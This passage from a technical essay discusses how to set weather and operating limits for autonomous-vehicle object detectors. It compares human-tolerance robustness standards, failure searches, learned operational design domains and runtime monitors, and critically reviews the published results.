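These arguments justify describing conditions in words and including weather in an ODD, but not choosing the numbers by eye. A dispatcher can follow "no driving below 100 m visibility" as easily as "no driving below 60 m", so readability is no reason to prefer either. The limit should depend on the particular vehicle's brakes, speed and measured detection distance in fog. An operator without those measurements can still set a cautious limit, as long as nobody mistakes it for a finding about the model.

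A strict fog limit may be sensible, but it is not evidence that the system works in clear weather, so the criticism of clear-weather testing still applies. A company can keep its ODD readable and still test in much finer categories than the ODD contains. Czarnecki and Salay recommend that a specification for detecting pedestrians should list variations in clothing along with levels of light and obstruction.

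Some known weaknesses cannot be turned into limits in an operational design domain. An operator can park a vehicle when fog is forecast, but can't forbid pedestrians to wear reflective clothing. Excluding roadworks at night, which the categories in PAS 1883 can express, would avoid many of the people who wear it, but not a runner in a reflective jacket. Protecting that runner requires a better detector or a car driving slowly enough to stop even if it recognises them late.

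## Setting limits from human tolerance or from measured model performance

An operator can set limits from measurements instead of by eye. One way is to measure how much damage to an image people tolerate and require the model to tolerate as much. The other is to find the conditions in which the model starts to fail and keep the vehicle out of them.

### People as a minimum standard

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) propose in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* that if a change to a picture does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect an image model's decisions either.

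Hu and colleagues require the model to recognise whatever people recognise, and they test whether it does because models often don't. Someone who assumed shared difficulty would expect the model to meet this requirement and so would have little reason to check.

To apply the rule, Hu and colleagues needed a measure of how much a picture has changed. A program's settings are a poor measure, because the same increase in brightness can improve a dark photograph and spoil a bright one. They used a formula called Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the information a person could take from the original picture remains in the damaged one. Visual change is then

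Δv = 1 − VIF

A Δv of 0 means no information is lost, and 1 means all of it is. Hu and colleagues also set Δv to 0 if the change improves the picture, or if a second formula predicts that people can't see the change. In their examples, a brightened photograph of a car has a Δv of 0.507 and a blurred one has 0.985. They say people have no trouble seeing the car in either, but ResNet-50 failed on the blurred one.

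The rule becomes two requirements, which apply only within the human-tolerated range:

- Correctness preserved: the model must be at least as accurate on the damaged pictures as on the clear ones.
- Prediction preserved: the model must give a damaged picture the same label as its original at least as often as it does for pictures with barely any damage.

The second requirement doesn't need correct labels, so a company could check it on unlabelled recordings from its own vehicles.

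The thresholds come from the judgments of about 2,000 online participants. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, as in the Tübingen experiments, but chose only between "car" and "not car". Five people judged every picture, and Hu and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of clear and damaged pictures for each of eight corruptions. The researchers then sorted the pairs by Δv and looked for the point where people's accuracy, or their consistency, fell significantly below normal.

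For frost, people's accuracy held up to a Δv of 0.84 and their consistency up to 0.91. The accuracy thresholds for the other corruptions ranged from 0.48 for random colour changes to 0.98 for out-of-focus blur.

These thresholds depend partly on the size of the experiment. With few answers at each level of damage, people's accuracy can drop by several points before a statistical test detects it. A larger experiment would detect smaller drops, which would lower the thresholds and make the requirement easier for a model to meet.

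### How 13 models did

Hu and colleagues tested six models on ImageNet photographs and seven on the much smaller CIFAR-10 pictures, and they measured separate human thresholds for CIFAR-10. None of the 13 models met either requirement with 95% confidence for any corruption. The table shows the models that frost affected most and least, with accuracy in per cent.

| Model and pictures | Clear | Frost within the human-tolerated range | Loss |
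|---|---|---|---|
| Least affected, ImageNet | 99.7 | 99.5 | 0.2 |
| Most affected (ResNet-50), ImageNet | 99.6 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Least affected, CIFAR-10 | 99.6 | 97.7 | 1.9 |
| Most affected, CIFAR-10 | 99.5 | 94.1 | 5.3 |

The ImageNet losses are tiny, and the test was almost impossible to pass. ResNet-50 was already right on 99.5% of the clear pictures, and given the uncertainty that Hu and colleagues report for it in noise, it would have had to be about one percentage point more accurate on the noisy pictures to pass.

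High scores were also easy to get on this task. The test pictures came from the ImageNet validation set, in which only about one picture in a hundred shows a car. Unless Hu and colleagues balanced the sample, a model that always answered "not car" would have been right about 99% of the time. The losses on CIFAR-10, where the worst model lost 8 points when contrast was reduced, are better evidence that models fail within the range people tolerate.

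The two requirements can expose different faults. One of the seven CIFAR-10 models had the second-smallest loss of accuracy under JPEG compression, but was the worst at keeping its answers the same. On a moving car, such a model might recognise a vehicle in one frame and miss it in the next.

### The whole range of damage

*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares people and models over the whole range of corruption, from an untouched picture to one with no visual information left, instead of using the threshold. The study tested 14 corruptions on 21 models and 7,718 people. The people again saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, but chose among 16 categories.

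Shen and colleagues plot accuracy against Δv and take the average height of the curve as the score, which they call visually continuous corruption robustness. They then compare the human and model curves in two ways:

closeness to people = 1 − (people's lead / people's score)

superiority = model's lead / model's score

People's lead is the gap between the curves wherever people are ahead, averaged over the whole range, and the model's lead is calculated the same way where the model is ahead. Keeping the two separate prevents a model's success on very damaged pictures from hiding its failures on mildly damaged ones.

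In frost, a standard ResNet-50 scored 0.429, with a closeness of 0.52 and a superiority of 0.01. These figures imply that people scored about 0.81. Over the range, people led by an average of 39 percentage points and the model by half a point. The 39-point gap is far larger than the half-point loss in the earlier study, mainly because choosing among 16 categories is harder than spotting a car and the score includes frost too thick for people to tolerate.

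No model matched people's accuracy over the full range of any corruption. The gap was largest for blur, as it was in the 2021 comparison by Geirhos and colleagues. With Gaussian noise, three models were at least as consistent as people at every level, and more accurate than people once Δv exceeded 0.85. The models closest to people were mostly vision transformers.

The experiment also tested whether corruptions that affect people alike affect models alike. There was no statistically detectable difference in how four kinds of noise lowered people's accuracy, or in how five kinds of blur did. The models' responses varied more. For example, in heavy noise they did better on uniform noise than on Gaussian noise. A company could therefore apply human results for one kind of noise to another, but would have to test its model on each.

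Training can narrow the gap. When Shen and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 further on about 12,000 pictures, its score in frost rose to 0.575 and its closeness rose to 0.69. The test used the same kind of frost as the training, so the gain might not carry over to other weather.

### Gaps in the human standard

A requirement based on human tolerance doesn't cover conditions beyond the point where people begin to fail. It is a minimum for the model, and an operator who used it as a weather limit would again park the vehicle in conditions that only people find hard. On the luminance checkerboard in LAION-C, the average person was right about half the time, while one model was almost always right. The superiority score can reveal such cases, which the two pass-or-fail requirements miss.

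The requirements also miss failures on clear pictures, because they compare each damaged picture with its undamaged original. If a detector misses a pedestrian in reflective strips whether or not the picture has frost, the frost has not lowered its accuracy. Hu and colleagues give an example in which ResNet-50 is right on a third of the clear pictures and a third of the brightened ones, and so counts as preserving correctness. A safety case would need a separate minimum accuracy on clear pictures for each subset of the data.

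The thresholds hold only for pictures like those in the experiment. The accuracy threshold for frost was 0.84 on ImageNet but 0.61 on CIFAR-10, whose pictures look blurred to people even before any damage. Hu and colleagues expect that a threshold can be reused for road scenes from the same area, taken with cameras of similar quality. To check this, they compared random subsets of their ImageNet results with the full set and found matching curves, though some match was inevitable because each subset held 60% of the same data.

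The short exposure probably makes the standard too lenient for driving, since a driver has longer to look and might tolerate much more frost.

Frost is also the only weather condition in either study. VIF is suited to damage that fades a picture or adds noise, so it should work reasonably well for fog. Shen and colleagues exclude changes that move parts of the picture, which would rule out cases where a raindrop on the lens bends the light from a pedestrian.

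### Finding where a detector fails

Limits can also come directly from the model's errors. Pettersen and Zhu search for the weather strength at which a detector first fails, but their fog settings are percentages in a program, and an operator needs metres. With the fog equation, the same search can produce a visibility limit:

1. Choose the object and distance that matter. On a wet road, a car travelling at 48 km/h needs about 51 m to stop, so it has to detect a pedestrian at that distance.
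2. Collect clear pictures of pedestrians at that distance, taken with the vehicle's own camera. Include different clothing, poses and backgrounds.
3. Add fog to each picture in small steps, starting with thin fog. Add camera noise after the fog, since real fog does not fade it.
4. Run the detector at every step and record the visibility at which it first misses the pedestrian.
5. Set the limit from the pedestrians that disappear earliest, not from the average.
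6. Check the result on pictures of real fog before relying on it.

Suppose that in a hypothetical test with 1,000 pedestrians, the detector stops detecting ten of them before visibility falls to 90 m and half of them before it falls to 40 m. A limit of 40 m, the median, would allow driving in fog where the detector misses half the pedestrians at 51 m. A limit of 90 m would keep the misses to about 1%.

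In the fourth step, Pettersen and Zhu test up to 41 strengths per picture. A search that repeatedly halves the range would need only about six, but it works only if a detector that fails in thin fog also fails in all thicker fog, and they consider it unclear whether detectors behave this way. If a detector loses a pedestrian in thin fog and finds them again in thicker fog, the halving search could miss the failure.

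Pettersen and Zhu compare each result with the detector's own output on the clear picture, so a pedestrian the detector misses there never counts as a failure. Comparing with the correct label, as in the fourth step above, avoids this problem.

### Searching for weak slices

A search over weather conditions tests only the conditions somebody has thought to vary. Measuring the error rate separately for each group of images that share a label extends the test to every labelled property, so engineers can restrict the operational design domain (ODD) or collect more training images wherever the error rate is high.

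A program can also look for weak slices that nobody has labelled. It runs the model on a large set of labelled pictures and describes each picture by a list of numbers, usually taken from inside another network. It then groups pictures with similar numbers and ranks the groups by error rate. A person looks through the worst groups and tries to name what the pictures in each have in common. This could reveal, for example, that the model often fails on people in work clothes, even if nobody had suspected it.

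Some of the groups will have high error rates only by chance. Suppose a model gets 5% of pictures wrong at random, and the program examines 1,000 groups of 50 pictures. About three groups will have an error rate of 16% or more. Engineers therefore need to collect fresh pictures of the suspected kind and test the model again. A group may also have no meaning that people can put into words. Such a group may still help engineers choose training pictures, but they can't write it into an ODD.

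In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) avoid that difficulty by grouping pictures only by properties that people can understand. They ran a YOLOv5 detector on dashcam pictures from BDD100K and recorded whether it missed an object in each. A learning program then grouped 6,127 of the pictures by eight properties, including weather, type of road, time of day, brightness and contrast. It produced ten groups, each with a typical picture and a rule that predicts whether the detector is reliable in that group.

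The program marked two groups of pictures as unreliable, one whose typical picture showed a city street on a clear night and one whose typical picture showed a city street on an overcast day. It counted as reliable a group whose typical picture showed a snowy city street by day. Anyone choosing by eye would probably have excluded the snowy group and kept the overcast one.

Salvi and colleagues turned the groups into an ODD in the style of ISO 34503. This ODD allows clear, partly cloudy, overcast and snowy weather, and excludes the two unreliable groups. Rain and fog are not among the allowed conditions, apparently because none of the typical pictures for the reliable groups showed them.

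Even inside this ODD, where the detector counts as "reliable", it still missed at least one object in about 41% of the test pictures, judging by the published scores. Salvi and colleagues also worked through a safety case for a stopped car ahead and arrived at 0.00051 dangerous misses per frame, or one every 196 seconds at ten frames per second. To be cautious, they count every such miss as a crash. In their scenario, a crash takes 14 missed frames in a row, so the true crash rate should be much lower. They leave it to a safety expert to decide whether the result is acceptable.

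### Operating domains learned from tests

A simulator can produce failures that are too dangerous or too rare to collect on the road. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* (Torfah and Seshia, 2022) uses a driving example to show how a program can learn when a system is about to leave its operational design domain. The method treats the system as a black box, so it doesn't need access to the network's weights.

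*Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes how such learning works. Engineers first define what counts as a failure, such as leaving the lane. A program runs the system through many simulated drives and records which fail. It then learns a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. The definition of failure can use information available only in the simulator, such as the car's exact position, but the tree has to use what the car can observe. Torfah and Seshia add a loop that looks for cases the learned monitor gets wrong and uses them to improve it.

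A tree of this kind could contain a rule such as "if the sun is low and straight ahead, leave the ODD", even if no one had suspected that low sun was a problem. But it can learn only about conditions that the simulator varies and renders realistically. If every simulated pedestrian wears ordinary clothes, the tree will contain no rule about reflective strips.

An ODD learned from data does not always reflect the model's errors. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, build one from recorded conditions that somebody has already marked as inside or outside. Each inside recording gives nearby conditions a score between 0 and 1, which falls with distance. The scores combine as

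total score = 1 − (1 − score₁) × (1 − score₂) × …

so a new condition that scores 0.6 from each of two recordings has a total of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. The condition belongs to the ODD if its total reaches a set threshold. If a recording marked as outside scores too high, the program shrinks the reach of its neighbours until the score is low enough.

Christensen and colleagues intend the method for certification and tested it on an aviation example. The same recordings always produce the same ODD, regardless of their order, which makes the ODD easier to audit. But the ODD describes where somebody decided the system should operate, rather than where its model works. A developer could account for machine difficulty by marking the conditions in which the model failed as outside the ODD.

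All these methods depend on the test data. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) notes that any claim that a test set represents an ODD needs strong justification. A low error rate in fog is weak evidence if all the foggy pictures came from one motorway on one morning.

### Checks that run while the vehicle drives

No written limit will cover every picture on which a detector fails, so some researchers add a second program to monitor the detector. The monitor examines each picture, or the detector's internal response to it, and raises an alarm if the detector has probably missed something. The vehicle can then slow down or hand over control. Tesla's system for detecting poor visibility, which NHTSA is investigating, has a related purpose.

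*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* proposes three measures for such a check. Safety gain is the harm it prevents, residual hazard is the harm that remains, and availability cost is the useful service it interrupts. Salvi and colleagues used these measures to test their rules as a live monitor on pictures not used to train the program. In the table, each figure is a percentage of the pictures.

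| Monitor | Detector failed, alarm | Detector failed, no alarm | Detector worked, alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.2 | 19.4 | 23.6 |
| Decision tree | 19.3 | 22.1 | 20.6 |
| Neural network | 3.3 | 44.2 | 5.0 |
| Fuzzy rules | 1.8 | 39.7 | 1.4 |

Salvi and colleagues' method, which they call fuzzy rules, rarely interrupted the detector when it was working, but caught only about 4% of its failures. The random monitor caught half, but raised an alarm on 44% of all pictures. Alarms from the fuzzy rules were right 55% of the time, a little better than the 41% that random alarms would achieve. The first two columns should have the same total for every monitor, since the detector is the same. They don't, so the monitors may not have been tested on exactly the same pictures.

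Salvi and colleagues conclude that their monitor increases safety without reducing availability, but their results support only the claim about availability. The safety gain was zero for dangerous misses of a stopped car. The test included only about 11 such pictures, and random alarms at the same low rate would also have missed all 11 about 70% of the time, so the test was too small to show whether the monitor can prevent a collision.

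Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, report a clearer benefit from a check that uses a second, more broadly trained network. The detector, YOLOv8, and a general image model, DINO, both process the picture. A third network turns each model's internal description of the picture into a list of 64 numbers and compares the two lists. It was trained on photographs to produce similar lists when the detector had found everyone and different lists when it had missed someone.

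The next table gives the percentage of people the detector found in the pictures each check accepted. Zimmermann and colleagues set each check to reject 5% of the pictures on which the detector worked. The novelty check tests whether a picture is unlike the training set, and the DINO check uses the general model without the detector's internal description.

| Check | Ordinary photographs | Rain, snow and fog | Average of six unusual sets |
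|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 66.1 | 29.1 |
| Novelty (KNN) | 65.1 | 68.3 | 32.8 |
| DINO alone | 69.1 | 65.2 | 30.0 |
| DINO and detector | 84.5 | 71.4 | 34.2 |

On ordinary photographs, the combined check cut the share of missed people from 35.7% to 15.5%. The novelty check hardly helped, because the detector often misses people in pictures that are not unusual. This is another reason not to rely on excluding strange-looking conditions. However, the comparison favours the combined check, because only it had been trained on examples of failure.

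In bad weather, the combined check reduced missed people by only about a sixth. Across the six unusual sets, which include drawings and tattoos as well as weather, the detector still missed about two thirds of the people in accepted pictures. The paper's own results contradict the 85% figure in its conclusion for "novel visual domains".

The figures also leave out some of the check's drawbacks. Besides the 5% of good pictures, the check rejects many in which the detector did miss someone, and the vehicle has to respond each time. Zimmermann and colleagues count a picture as unsafe if the detector misses even one person in a crowd, so the alarm might sound almost constantly on a busy street. Running a second large network also takes time, so they suggest checking only some frames, which would leave gaps between checks.

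### Limits after a software update

A limit based on a model's errors applies only to that version of the model. Retraining can improve a detector in sun flare and make it worse in snow, as Pettersen and Zhu found with the racing team's cone detectors. If an operator then raises the sun flare limit but leaves the snow limit unchanged, the car will drive in snow that the new version handles worse than the old one did.

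The human-tolerated range depends on people, the task and the kind of picture, so it doesn't change with the software. After one human experiment, a company can reuse the thresholds for every new version of the software, though it must test each version against them. But a new camera changes the pictures, so the company may need new human thresholds as well as new tests of the model.

The model's tests are fairly easy to repeat if they are automated. Pettersen and Zhu ran theirs on a desktop computer with 57,400 synthetic pictures. Real fog pictures take longer to collect, but a company can reuse them as long as it does not also train on them. It could then hold back an update until the new version meets the old limits in every slice, or it could change the limits.

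The live checks need the same care. The network that compares YOLOv8 with DINO learned from one detector's failures, and its predictions may be wrong for a new one. Salvi and colleagues designed rules that can keep learning from new examples after the detector changes, but until there are enough examples, the rules will still partly describe the old detector.

### What a regulator can read

A dispatcher can apply a limit in metres of visibility, but nobody can apply "Δv up to 0.84" on the road, because calculating Δv requires a clear image of the same scene, which a camera in fog doesn't have. The human standard is therefore useful for approving a model before it is used on the road, but not for deciding when a vehicle should stop.

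The exclusions in Salvi and colleagues' ODD are hard to interpret, even though the ODD looks readable. One bars the detector from city streets on clear nights when brightness, contrast and clearness are 18.167, 2.18 and 0.12. These are the values of a single typical picture. A regulator could not tell from them whether a street with a brightness of 25 is allowed, because the learned rules define the boundary.

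*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that engineers often use learned models because they can't fully specify the conditions of the task. A limit simple enough for a dispatcher to use will therefore always be a rough approximation of where the model works.

A regulator can judge the evidence for a written limit without reading the model's internal limits. It can ask how far away the detector finds a pedestrian in fog at 100 m visibility, how many pictures the test used, which clothing the pedestrians wore and which software version was running. NHTSA has asked Tesla for several figures of this kind. An outsider can't interpret the score inside a live check, but can judge the check by its missed failures and false alarms, provided the company reports them separately for clear weather, fog and each group of cases where the detector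 is known to do poorly.
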